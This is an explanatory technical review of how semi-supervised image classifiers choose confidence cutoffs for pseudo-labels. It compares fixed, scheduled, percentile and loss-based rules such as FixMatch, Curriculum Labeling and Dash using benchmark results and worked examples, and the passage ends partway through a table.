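# Confidence thresholds for pseudo-labels: fixed, scheduled and self-adaptive rules, and what carries over to labels from a weaker model

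## Pseudo-labels, confidence and the choice of a cutoff

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples together with a much larger set of unlabeled ones. It suits the many fields where photographs, scans and documents are easy to collect but take people, sometimes experts, time to label. In classification, a label names one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. The label budget is the number of human-labeled examples available for training.

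A common way to use unlabeled examples is to train on pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model assigns to those examples. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so training usually includes only those for which the model's confidence reaches a cutoff, also called a threshold and written τ. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to set τ. FixMatch uses one fixed cutoff, FlexMatch uses a separate one for each class, and FreeMatch computes its cutoffs from the model's own predictions. SoftMatch replaces the cutoff with a gradual weight. Newer work still builds on these methods. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, adds its own procedure to them.

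A classifier's output for one example is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. If the output for a photograph is cat 0.90, dog 0.07 and truck 0.03, the pseudo-label is "cat" and the confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is 0.90. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions lie from the targets. The standard loss is cross-entropy:

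H(target, prediction) = −Σ target(c) · log prediction(c), summed over the classes c

When the target puts all its weight on one class, the sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that class. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.50 gives 0.69, and 0.10 gives 2.30. The formula is the same for human labels and pseudo-labels, so a wrong pseudo-label trains the model toward its class just as a right one does.

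### Learning from one's own output

Training a model on its own labels is an idea much older than deep learning. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the optimal detector. Scudder showed that it no longer does so when its own output replaces the teacher, although "in any practical case it performs almost as well".

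*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave the technique its present name and applied it to deep networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. Lee recomputed the pseudo-labels at every update and used all of them, whatever their confidence. To limit the damage from bad early labels, Lee gave the unlabeled part of the loss zero weight for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then raised the weight linearly until epoch 600. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) cites Lee for keeping only confident pseudo-labels, but Lee's paper contains no such rule.

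Using every label risks confirmation bias, in which a model reinforces its own errors by training on them. A wrong prediction becomes a target, training on it raises the model's confidence in the wrong class, and the next round of labeling repeats the mistake. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labeling gave validation errors of 11.40% on CIFAR-10 and 48.54% on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their two labels, reduced these to 7.16% and 41.80%. With only 500 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup still left an error of 32.10%. With so few labels, a batch of 100 images held about one human-labeled example, so Arazo and colleagues also set a minimum number of human-labeled images per batch.

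So a cutoff is one of several remedies. Its role is to keep doubtful labels out of the loss altogether, which works only if the doubtful labels are the ones with low confidence.

### How far confidence can be trusted

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, partly because cross-entropy loss against a single-class target keeps falling until the predicted probability of that class reaches 1, even for an ambiguous image.

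Pseudo-labels add to that pressure. Lee measured the entropy of the network's predictions on unlabeled digits, which is high when probability is spread over many classes and low when it is concentrated on one. Pseudo-labeling lowered it from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Lee considered this the benefit of the method, because it moves the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) identifies the same entropy-lowering term as a potential source of miscalibration. Both can be true, because the term helps where the classes form separate clusters but also raises confidence in wrong labels.

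*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) examined FixMatch and FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 and found that predictions with confidence above 0.90 were correct less than 65% of the time. Late in training, both methods were still using wrong pseudo-labels for more than 13% of the unlabeled data. *CoVar* (2026) reports the same problem in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, and proposes also considering how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. According to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), cutoffs work empirically but are justified only heuristically. It adds that newer architectures are better calibrated, though imperfectly, and that calibration gets worse when the data shift.

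Overconfidence alone doesn't necessarily ruin a cutoff, because if a model overstates every confidence by a similar amount, a higher τ compensates. But correct labels must mostly have higher confidence than wrong ones, and no choice of τ can make up for a bad ranking.

### Weak and strong augmentation

FixMatch and its successors combine pseudo-labels with consistency training, which assumes that a model should give similar predictions for two distorted versions, or augmentations, of the same input. In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, weak augmentation flips an image left to right half the time (except in images of house numbers) and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction. Strong augmentation applies randomly chosen changes of color, contrast, rotation or shape, then blanks out a patch of the image.

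The model assigns the pseudo-label using the weakly augmented version of an image and learns to predict that label from the strongly augmented version. The label is more reliable because the weakly augmented image is nearly intact, and predicting it from the heavily distorted version is harder. If both steps used the same picture, training would do little more than raise the model's confidence in the prediction it had just made. When Sohn and colleagues used weak augmentation for both steps on CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. When they assigned the labels on strongly augmented images instead, training diverged early.

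Here, "weak" and "strong" describe how heavily an image is distorted, not how capable a model is.

### Quantity and quality

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, found a common form for the different selection rules. Each unlabeled example i gets a weight λᵢ, and the unlabeled part of the loss over N examples is

(1/N) · Σ λᵢ · H(pseudo-label i, prediction for the strongly augmented example i)

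A hard cutoff sets λᵢ to 1 when the confidence is at least τ and to 0 otherwise. Using every pseudo-label means giving all of them the same weight. Two definitions then describe any such rule:

quantity = (1/N) · Σ λᵢ

quality = Σ λᵢ · correctᵢ / Σ λᵢ

Here correctᵢ is 1 if pseudo-label i matches the true class and 0 if it does not. Quantity is the average weight given to unlabeled examples, which under a hard cutoff is the share kept. Quality is the weighted share of the used pseudo-labels that are correct. (Chen and colleagues describe quality as a weighted "error", but their formula counts correct labels, so higher is better. They also allow a maximum weight other than 1.) Computing quality requires the true labels of the unlabeled data. Researchers have these labels because they start with fully labeled datasets and hide most of the labels. Someone with data that is actually unlabeled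 can observe the quantity but has to guess at the quality.

An invented batch of eight unlabeled items, with three possible classes (A, B and C), illustrates the definitions here and the rules in later sections.

| Predicted class | Confidence | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | correct |
| A | 0.97 | correct |
| A | 0.96 | correct |
| A | 0.78 | wrong |
| B | 0.90 | correct |
| B | 0.70 | correct |
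| C | 0.62 | correct |
| C | 0.48 | wrong |

Using every label gives a quantity of 1 and a quality of 6/8, or 0.75. The average confidence is 0.80, so the model seems slightly overconfident, though eight items are too few to be sure.

A cutoff of 0.85 keeps four labels, all of them correct, for a quantity of 0.5 and a quality of 1. It discards two correct labels, B at 0.70 and C at 0.62, and the second is the batch's only information about class C. Lowering the cutoff to 0.75 adds only the wrong A, and quality drops to 0.80. A cutoff of 0.60 also keeps the two correct labels, for a quantity of 0.875 and a quality of 6/7, about 0.86. No single cutoff keeps all six correct labels and excludes both wrong ones, because the wrong A at 0.78 ranks above the correct B at 0.70.

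Chen and colleagues call the tension between the two measures the quantity-quality trade-off. It is a tendency that holds to the extent that accuracy rises steadily with confidence. They write that when one measure increases, the other must decrease, which is too strict, because lowering the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.60 raises both.

A cutoff can discard many correct pseudo-labels if it is too high, or admit many incorrect ones if it is too low. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and four labels, Chen and colleagues found that FixMatch's high cutoff excluded around 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the labels that FlexMatch used were incorrect. This result is little evidence of how often either failure happens on photographs.

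### The benchmarks and what "40 labels" means

Nearly all comparisons of cutoff rules for images use the same five datasets. Researchers keep a few labels, hide the rest, and report the error rate on separate test images.

| Benchmark | Contents | Meaning of a small label budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training images, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes of animals and vehicles | 40 labels = 4 per class |
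| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 training images, 32×32 pixels, 100 classes | 400 labels = 4 per class |
| SVHN | 73,257 training images of house-number digits, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 40 labels = 4 per class |
| STL-10 | 5,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled images, 96×96 pixels, 10 classes | 40 labels = 4 per class |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training images, 1,000 classes | Usually a percentage: 10% is roughly 100 per class |

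The smallest usual label budget for CIFAR-100 is 400, because 40 labels would leave at least 60 classes without an example. On ImageNet, 40 labels would leave at least 960 classes without one. Unlike the other datasets, STL-10 also includes unlabeled images that belong to none of its ten classes.

Label sets this small leave a lot of room for unlabeled data to help. Sohn and colleagues also trained networks on only the labeled CIFAR-10 images, strongly augmented with random transformations. The error was 64% with 40 labels, 39% with 250 and 13% with 4,000.

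Those networks started from random parameters, whereas most people would now start from a pretrained model. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, used vision models pretrained on very large image collections. DINOv2, for example, reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its parameters frozen and a linear classifier trained on top from a limited number of labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore assembled six harder datasets, including medical images, satellite photographs and a counting task. On these, fine-tuning the pretrained models on the labeled images alone often matched or beat FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch, which also used the unlabeled images. The older benchmark results still allow a fair comparison between cutoff rules, but they are a poor guide to how much any of these rules would add to a pretrained model.

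### Where the labels come from

In FixMatch, the learner generates the pseudo-labels and recomputes them at every step, so their accuracy rises and falls with the learner's.

A copy of the learner can do the labeling instead, which makes the targets steadier. Laine and Aila (2017), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, combined the network's outputs from different epochs into one target. Mean Teacher, another method of that year, keeps a second network whose parameters, as Arazo and colleagues describe it, are an exponential moving average of the learner's. A moving average of this kind is a running mean that discounts older values:

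new average = m · old average + (1 − m) · new value

With m = 0.999, a typical choice, a new value of 0.8 moves an average of 0.6000 only to 0.6002, and the influence of any single value halves after about 700 further updates. The same formula also smooths statistics that several of the adaptive cutoffs depend on, such as a model's average confidence. Self-training is training in which the pseudo-labels come from the learner itself, or from an earlier or averaged copy of it.

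The labels can also come from a separate model. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, count this as pseudo-labeling, including knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) takes its labels from a foundation model, a large model with broad prior training. Zhang and colleagues pool the predictions of several fine-tuned vision models and report that this reduces the need to select among pseudo-labels. A separate model that does not change while the student trains is a fixed teacher. The student can copy its mistakes, but the student's progress does not affect the labels it receives.

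In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong student learns from labels produced by a fixed, less capable teacher, called the weak supervisor. The open question is whether the student can become more accurate than those labels, and whether selecting or weighting them by confidence helps.

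## FixMatch: one fixed cutoff for all classes

FixMatch uses one cutoff, 0.95, for every class throughout training. Sohn and colleagues designed it to simplify earlier methods that also took a training target from a weakly augmented image and trained on a strongly augmented version of it. FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch keep most of its procedure but change the rule for selecting labels.

### One training step

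Each step takes a batch of 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images.

1. The model predicts the classes of the labeled images after weak augmentation. Cross-entropy against the human labels gives the labeled part of the loss.
2. The model predicts class probabilities for the weakly augmented version of each unlabeled image.
3. If the largest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss in this step.
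4. The model predicts the class of the strongly augmented version of each image that passed. Cross-entropy against the pseudo-label gives the unlabeled part of the loss.
5. A single update adjusts the model to lower both parts together.

With B labeled and N unlabeled images in the batch, the loss is

(1/B) · Σ H(human label, prediction for the weakly augmented image)
+ w · (1/N) · Σ [confidence ≥ τ] · H(pseudo-label, prediction for the strongly augmented image)

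The square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and w is a fixed weight on the whole unlabeled part. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and w to 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, whatever the label budget, and trained for 2²⁰ steps, about a million. Over that many steps, the model processes each CIFAR image roughly 9,400 times and labels it afresh each time, so an image that fails the cutoff once has many later chances to pass.

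In the invented eight-item batch, a cutoff of 0.95 keeps only the items with confidence 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96. All three are labeled A and all are correct, so the quantity is 3/8, or 0.375, and the quality is 1. The cutoff excludes both wrong labels, but it also discards three of the six correct ones, including the B at 0.90, and the unlabeled loss then includes no examples of B or C.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 to class A on the strongly augmented versions of the three items. Their losses are 0.22, 0.51 and 0.92, which add up to 1.65. FixMatch divides this total by the number of all items, eight, rather than the three it kept, so the unlabeled loss is 0.21 instead of 0.55. A batch with few confident predictions therefore has little influence on the update.

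### How much the value of the cutoff matters

Sohn and colleagues compared eight cutoffs on a single CIFAR-10 split with 250 labels, 25 per class. They measured the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

| Cutoff | Quantity | Quality | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 93.61% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100.00% | 94.60% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 94.65% | 5.09% |
| 0.85 | 99.31% | 95.68% | 5.12% |
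| 0.90 | 99.21% | 96.15% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 96.53% | 4.84% |
| 0.97 | 96.35% | 97.70% | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 97.94% | 5.05% |

(They describe the quantity column as the examples "masked out", but their formula counts the examples kept. They also report the share of wrong labels, which the table converts to quality.)

The default cutoff of 0.95 gave the lowest error, and raising it to 0.97 and 0.99 added 0.16 and 0.21 points. Lowering it to 0.75 reduced accuracy by a quarter of a point, and lowering it to 0.50 reduced accuracy by about one point. Sohn and colleagues write that a small cutoff reduces accuracy by more than 1.5 points, but only 0.25 had that large an effect.

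FixMatch concludes from these results that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity for reaching high accuracy. The table only weakly supports this. Even the strictest cutoff kept 92% of the images, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a cutoff discards half of the data. Quality also depends partly on the model's accuracy. At a cutoff of 0.25 every image passes, so the 6.39% of wrong pseudo-labels is the model's error rate on the unlabeled images, which almost equals its 6.40% error on the test images. Anything that improved the model would have lowered both error rates.

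A cutoff of 0.99 produced the cleanest pseudo-labels but a slightly higher error than 0.95. Differences this small may be noise, because FixMatch's error varied by ±0.33 points across five different sets of 250 labels, more than the gap between the best and worst cutoffs from 0.75 upward. The ablation shows only that, on this split, a very low cutoff hurt and any value from 0.75 to 0.99 worked about equally well.

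A harder task provides better evidence that quality matters. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* lowered the top cutoff in FlexMatch from 0.95 to 0.90 on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. Accuracy on images near a class boundary rose only from 33.28% to 34.15%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. In another test, with 100 labels, a trained selector picked out promising discarded images and returned them to training with their original pseudo-labels. This raised the error of all three methods tested, from 39.55% to 44.51% in the worst reported case, though by only 0.19 points for FreeMatch. Returning the images with corrected labels lowered the error, so the images were useful once their labels were fixed. None of the three methods was FixMatch, so the result applies to it only to the extent that a fixed cutoff discards similar images.

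### The curriculum "for free"

Many earlier methods, including Lee's, gradually raised the weight of the unlabeled loss. Sohn and colleagues found this unnecessary. They argue that the model's confidence is usually below τ early in training, so few pseudo-labels count, and that more pass as confidence grows. The cutoff may thus produce a curriculum, a progression from easy examples to hard ones, without a schedule for the weight.

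A fixed cutoff can replace a schedule because the unlabeled loss is divided by N. If 10% of the unlabeled images pass, the unlabeled loss is a tenth of what it would be if all of them passed with the same average loss. The share of images that pass therefore acts as a weight on the unlabeled loss, and it rises without a schedule.

How fast the share of images passing the cutoff rises depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, nearly every image passes by the end of training. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data*, tracked FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, a generous 100 per class. About 58% of the images passed after 200,000 steps and 84% at the end of training, when the remaining 16% still contributed nothing.

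The images that FixMatch discards tend to lie near class boundaries. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples* examined FixMatch halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. For each of the 50,000 training images, it divided the distance to the center of the true class by the distance to the nearest other class center, using the network's internal representation of the images. A ratio near 1 means that the image lies about midway between two classes. The median was 0.985 for discarded images and 0.425 for accepted ones. Some gap is expected, because low confidence nearly implies a position close to a boundary, but its size shows how little FixMatch learns at that stage from the images that would help it separate neighboring classes.

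This curriculum also follows the model's confidence, not its accuracy. If the model is overconfident, hard examples pass the cutoff before it can label them correctly. On CIFAR-100, where Rahman and colleagues found FixMatch overconfident, these errors can start early. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL*, argue that better rules for picking a cutoff largely fail to fix this problem, which leads to wrong labels, lower accuracy and longer training. Their alternative learns the confidence scores together with the cutoffs and includes an explicit setting for how much error to accept.

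### The cutoff does not work alone

Changing the augmentation made accuracy collapse or training diverge, as described earlier, even with a high cutoff. When Sohn and colleagues assigned pseudo-labels to images with no augmentation, the model overfitted to those labels.

The strong augmentation in these tests combined CTAugment, which applies random transformations and learns how severe to make them, with Cutout, which blanks out a square patch. Removing either one raised the error on the same 250-label split from 4.84% to 6.15%, a larger increase than lowering the cutoff to 0.50 caused. Raising the optimizer's momentum (the fraction of past updates that carries over into the next one) from 0.9 to 0.99 had a much larger effect, producing an error of 21.97%.

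With fewer labels, chance has a large effect too. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels, changing only the random seed, and got error rates from 5.46% to 13.32%. This range is about five times the gap in error rate between the best and worst cutoffs in the table above.

FixMatch then tried one label per class. On four randomly chosen sets of ten CIFAR-10 images, with four training runs each, accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, with a median of 64.28%. Accuracy varied less between runs on the same set, with 61% to 67% on the first and 68% to 75% on the second. This suggested that the choice of labeled images caused the variation, so the researchers tested it using an existing ranking of the CIFAR-10 images from most to least typical of their class. Median accuracy was 78% with ten highly typical images, 65% with ten from the middle of the ranking,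 and 10%, which is chance, with ten outliers. The ranking came from models trained on all the labels, so it doesn't help someone choosing which images to label.

All these runs used the same cutoff of 0.95. A cutoff selects the predictions that the model is most sure of, but those can be wrong when the ten labeled images are misleading. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) argues that with very few labels, overconfidence makes the scores less reliable, and the best value of τ depends on how accurate the model is.

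### A theory of why FixMatch generalizes

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, give a mathematical explanation that requires both the high cutoff and the strong augmentation. They assume that each class has two features, either of which is enough to recognize it. For a car, these might be its wheels and its lights. Most images show both features, but a small fraction show only one.

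When each class has two features, a network trained on labeled images alone tends to learn only one of them, and which one depends on its random starting parameters. The network can classify every image that shows both features, but it is right only about half the time on images that show one, because it may not have learned that feature.

FixMatch starts the same way. While few predictions pass the cutoff, the labeled loss dominates and the network learns one feature of each class. It can then label the two-feature images with high confidence, and because τ is close to 1, those labels are correct. Strong augmentation sometimes removes the learned feature, leaving an image with a correct pseudo-label and only the second feature. The network does badly on these images and has almost no loss on images that still show the learned feature. The the unlabeled loss therefore comes mostly from images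 with only the second feature, so the network learns that feature too. Li and colleagues prove that by the end of training the network classifies both one-feature and two-feature images almost perfectly.

The proof concerns a three-layer network, a large number of classes and far more unlabeled than labeled images. It treats weak augmentation as no change at all. The required cutoff is

τ = 1 − Õ(1/s²)

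where s reflects how many stray features of other classes appear in an image, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. More clutter requires a stricter cutoff. The formula does not single out 0.95, and the theorem states that a cutoff near 1 is sufficient, not that a lower one would fail.

It also assumes away much of the harm a fixed cutoff can do. By the end of the first phase, the network has learned a feature of every class, so plenty of correct labels from each class still pass a strict cutoff. In the eight-item batch, the network had done so only for class A.

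Li and colleagues' experiments support the part of the theory about augmentation. They replaced the randomly placed Cutout patch with one that covers the region the network relies on most. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels and a patch 4 pixels wide, this raised accuracy from 48.65% to 52.71%. At 16 pixels, half the width of the image, a random patch often hides an important feature anyway, and the gain shrank to 0.55 points, as the theory predicts.

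### Other tasks, other cutoffs

FixMatch's closest predecessor, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), also ignored unlabeled examples below a cutoff, but its cutoffs were lower than 0.95. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) set them to 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.5 for ImageNet. UDA sharpens the predicted probabilities instead of converting them into a single-class label. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T, with the temperature T at 0.4, and rescaling them to add up to 1. A prediction of cat 0.90, dog 0.07 and truck 0.03 becomes about 0.998, 0.002 and 0.0002. Above a high cutoff, a sharpened target is therefore almost the same as a single-class pseudo-label, and Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

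They also departed from 0.95 themselves:

| Experiment | Cutoff | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 10% of labels | 0.7 | 10 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 0.9 | 3 |

In the last case the model trained poorly without distribution alignment, which rescales the predictions so that their average class frequencies match those of the labeled data. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, adding distribution alignment cut the error from 49.95% to 40.14%, with no reported change to the cutoff. Correcting the model's bias toward certain classes before applying the cutoff therefore made a much larger difference on CIFAR-100 than any reasonable choice of τ did in the CIFAR-10 ablation.

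Someone with a new dataset therefore has to choose a value. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026), which uses FixMatch as a comparison method, tries 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 and picks the one with the best validation accuracy, because the cutoff can substantially affect performance. Validation requires labeled examples held out from training, and with four labels per class there are hardly any to spare. Zhang and colleagues instead ranked settings using seven statistics computed from unlabeled images. The settings they chose were on average 2.6 accuracy points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice.

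Their own method for pretrained models drops the cutoff. It fine-tunes a model on the labeled images, uses it to label all the unlabeled images once, and trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on every pseudo-label. The table gives average accuracy over twelve settings for CLIP, which was pretrained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, which was pretrained on images alone. Both were fine-tuned by training a small number of added parameters.

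| Training method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| All pseudo-labels from one model | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| All pseudo-labels, pooled from several models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Training on every label beat FixMatch, but when the labels came from one model, training on all of them was still worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. The gain came from pooling, which improves the labels themselves. The comparison with FixMatch does not isolate the effect of the cutoff, because FixMatch also relabels the images at every step.

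When models are pretrained, a fixed cutoff can do better or worse than adaptive ones, depending on the task. In the 2026 comparison in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples*, where all models started from pretrained parameters, FixMatch had a slightly lower average error than FlexMatch and FreeMatch on a set of medical images, but did far worse than both on CIFAR-100 with one label per class.

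## Cutoffs that rise, fall or follow a percentile over training

Several methods change the cutoff during training instead of keeping it fixed as FixMatch does. Curriculum Labeling starts with the most confident pseudo-labels and ends by using all of them, whereas Dash starts with all of them and becomes stricter. AdaMatch ties its cutoff to the model's confidence on the labeled data. All three use a global cutoff.

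### Curriculum Labeling: a larger share each round

Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues introduced Curriculum Labeling in 2020. FixMatch relabels images at every step, but Curriculum Labeling works in rounds:

1. Train a model on the labeled images.
2. Use it to label every unlabeled image, and rank these images by confidence.
3. Keep the top 20% of the ranking.
4. Reset the model's parameters and train it on the labeled images plus the kept ones.
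5. Return to step 2, keeping the top 40%, then 60%, 80% and finally 100%.

In round r, from 1 to 5, the cutoff is therefore

τ(r) = the (100 − 20r)th percentile of confidence over all unlabeled images

With a percentile rule, the schedule sets the share of pseudo-labels to keep, and the cutoff is the confidence at that point in the ranking. Inflating all the confidences without changing their order therefore doesn't change the selection, but a wrong label that ranks high still gets through.

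In the invented eight-item batch, widening the selection by a quarter at a time gives these values:

| Share kept | Implied cutoff | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Real data show a similar decline. *Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction* (2026) sorted pseudo-labels for image segmentation into five equal groups by a score computed during training, and measured how well each label overlapped the true regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap fell steadily from 0.871 in the top group to 0.549 in the bottom one. If the labels stayed the same, widening the selection from the top fifth to everything would lower the average overlap from 0.87 to 0.73. Curriculum Labeling relies on each retrained model labeling the remaining images better than the previous model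 did.

The method reached 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 68.87% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels. Kage and colleagues list FixMatch at 95.74% and 71.5% with the same amounts of labeled data. The comparison is rough because the networks may differ, but these results don't suggest that the percentile schedule beats a fixed cutoff when labels are fairly plentiful.

### What restarting the model adds

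Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues credit their results to the curriculum and to restarting the network before each round. If training simply continued, the network would keep parameters shaped by its earlier wrong labels, even after those labels had changed. After a restart, earlier rounds affect it only through the current labels. The method requires six training runs from scratch, one on the labeled images and one for each of the five rounds.

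Restarting does not fully break the cycle of confirmation bias, because a new network trained on a wrongly labeled image tends to learn that label and assign it again in the next round. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022), which trains models to locate points such as joints in images, adopts the restarts and also splits the unlabeled images into two fixed halves. In odd rounds the model trains on the first half and labels the second, and in even rounds it does the reverse, so no model labels the images it has just trained on.

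*Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) also resets its classifiers in each cycle to limit confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues proposed mixup and a minimum number of labeled images per batch for the same purpose, but within a single training run. Restarting a pretrained model takes less training, because it returns to the pretrained parameters. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a fresh copy of a pretrained model on every pseudo-label, which amounts to one such restart without gradually widening the set of pseudo-labels.

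### The same percentage of every class

A global percentile can fill up with whichever classes the model finds easiest. Class-balanced self-training, a method for segmentation, avoids this by ranking the predictions for each class separately and keeping the same percentage of each. *Prototypical Contrast Adaptation for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2022) uses a rule of this kind:

τ(c) = the confidence that the top η percent of predictions for class c reach

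With η at 50%, the cutoffs for the eight-item batch are 0.97 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.62 for C. They keep two As, one B and one C, all correct. A global cutoff of 0.85 also keeps four correct labels, but no Cs.

A fixed rate does not account for how well the model has learned each class. If the model is wrong about nearly everything it labels C, a 50% rate still admits half of those labels into training. The rule also does not equalize the number of examples per class, since a class that the model predicts too often still supplies more of them.

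A percentile cutoff also requires ranking the predictions by confidence, which a fixed cutoff does not. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) describes a group of self-training methods that examine the entire training set to compute the cutoff at every update. Ranking within one batch takes less computation, but the cutoff then always admits the same share of the batch, even if every prediction in it is poor.

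### Dash: a limit on the loss that tightens

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, select examples by their loss instead of their confidence. They keep an unlabeled image if its loss is at most

ρ(t) = C · γ^−(t−1) · ρ̂

Here ρ̂ is the average loss on the labeled images after a short initial phase, and t counts the reductions, starting from 1. Xu and colleagues set C to 1.0001 and γ to 1.27, so each reduction divides the limit by 1.27. They admit every unlabeled image for the first 10 epochs, then reduce the limit every 9 epochs until it reaches a floor of 0.05.

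A loss limit of ρ is equivalent to a confidence cutoff of exp(−ρ) when the target is the model's own single-class label for the same view of an image, because the loss is then −log(confidence). A limit of 0.69 corresponds to a cutoff of 0.50, and a limit of 0.051 corresponds to FixMatch's cutoff of 0.95.

Dash, however, takes the label from the weakly augmented image and the loss from the strongly augmented one. Its limit applies to the probability that the model assigns to the pseudo-label on the strongly augmented image, which is usually lower than on the weakly augmented one. The three items that FixMatch accepted in the earlier worked example had losses of 0.22, 0.51 and 0.92 after strong augmentation. Dash would accept all three with a limit of 1, only the first with a limit of 0.5, and none at the floor. The conversion is also approximate until the limit reaches the floor, because until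 then Dash trains on sharpened probabilities instead of single-class labels.

If the labeled loss starts at 1, the settings produce this schedule:

| Epoch (approximate) | Loss limit | Required probability on the strongly augmented image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 37 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 91 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 127 onward | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Training lasts 1,024 epochs, so the limit stays constant for almost 90% of the run. It reaches its constant value even sooner if the model has already fitted its few labeled images and ρ̂ is small. Dash is thus mostly a fixed rule with a permissive start, but it thresholds a different quantity from FixMatch.

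In the strict phase, an image passes the loss limit of 0.05 only if the model already predicts its pseudo-label almost perfectly, even under strong augmentation, so the model has little left to learn from it. In Li and colleagues' theory of FixMatch, the useful images are those in which strong augmentation hides the feature the model relies on, and these have high losses. Dash partly offsets the small losses by averaging over only the accepted images, whereas FixMatch divides by the size of the whole batch.

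### How much the tightening helps

These are the error rates with CTAugment, with the FixMatch figures taken from Sohn and colleagues:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | Dash |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 11.39 ± 3.35% | 9.16 ± 4.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 5.07 ± 0.33% | 4.78 ± 0.12% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 49.95 ± 3.01% | 44.83 ± 1.36% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 23.18 ± 0.11% | 22.77 ± 0.21% |
| SVHN, 40 | 7.65 ± 7.65% | 3.14 ± 1.60% |
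| STL-10, 1,000 | 5.17 ± 0.63% | 3.96 ± 0.25% |

Dash has the lower average error in every comparison, but with 40 labels the variation between runs is about as large as the gap or larger. The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, though even that has another possible explanation. Xu and colleagues reduced Dash's error to 43.31% by adding distribution alignment, and compared this with 44.28% for ReMixMatch, an earlier method that also uses alignment. Sohn and colleagues had already reported 40.14% for FixMatch with alignment. On those figures, FixMatch's fixed cutoff has a lower error than Dash's tightening limit when both use alignment, though the two results come from separate experiments.

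Xu and colleagues also varied γ on CIFAR-10:

| γ | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
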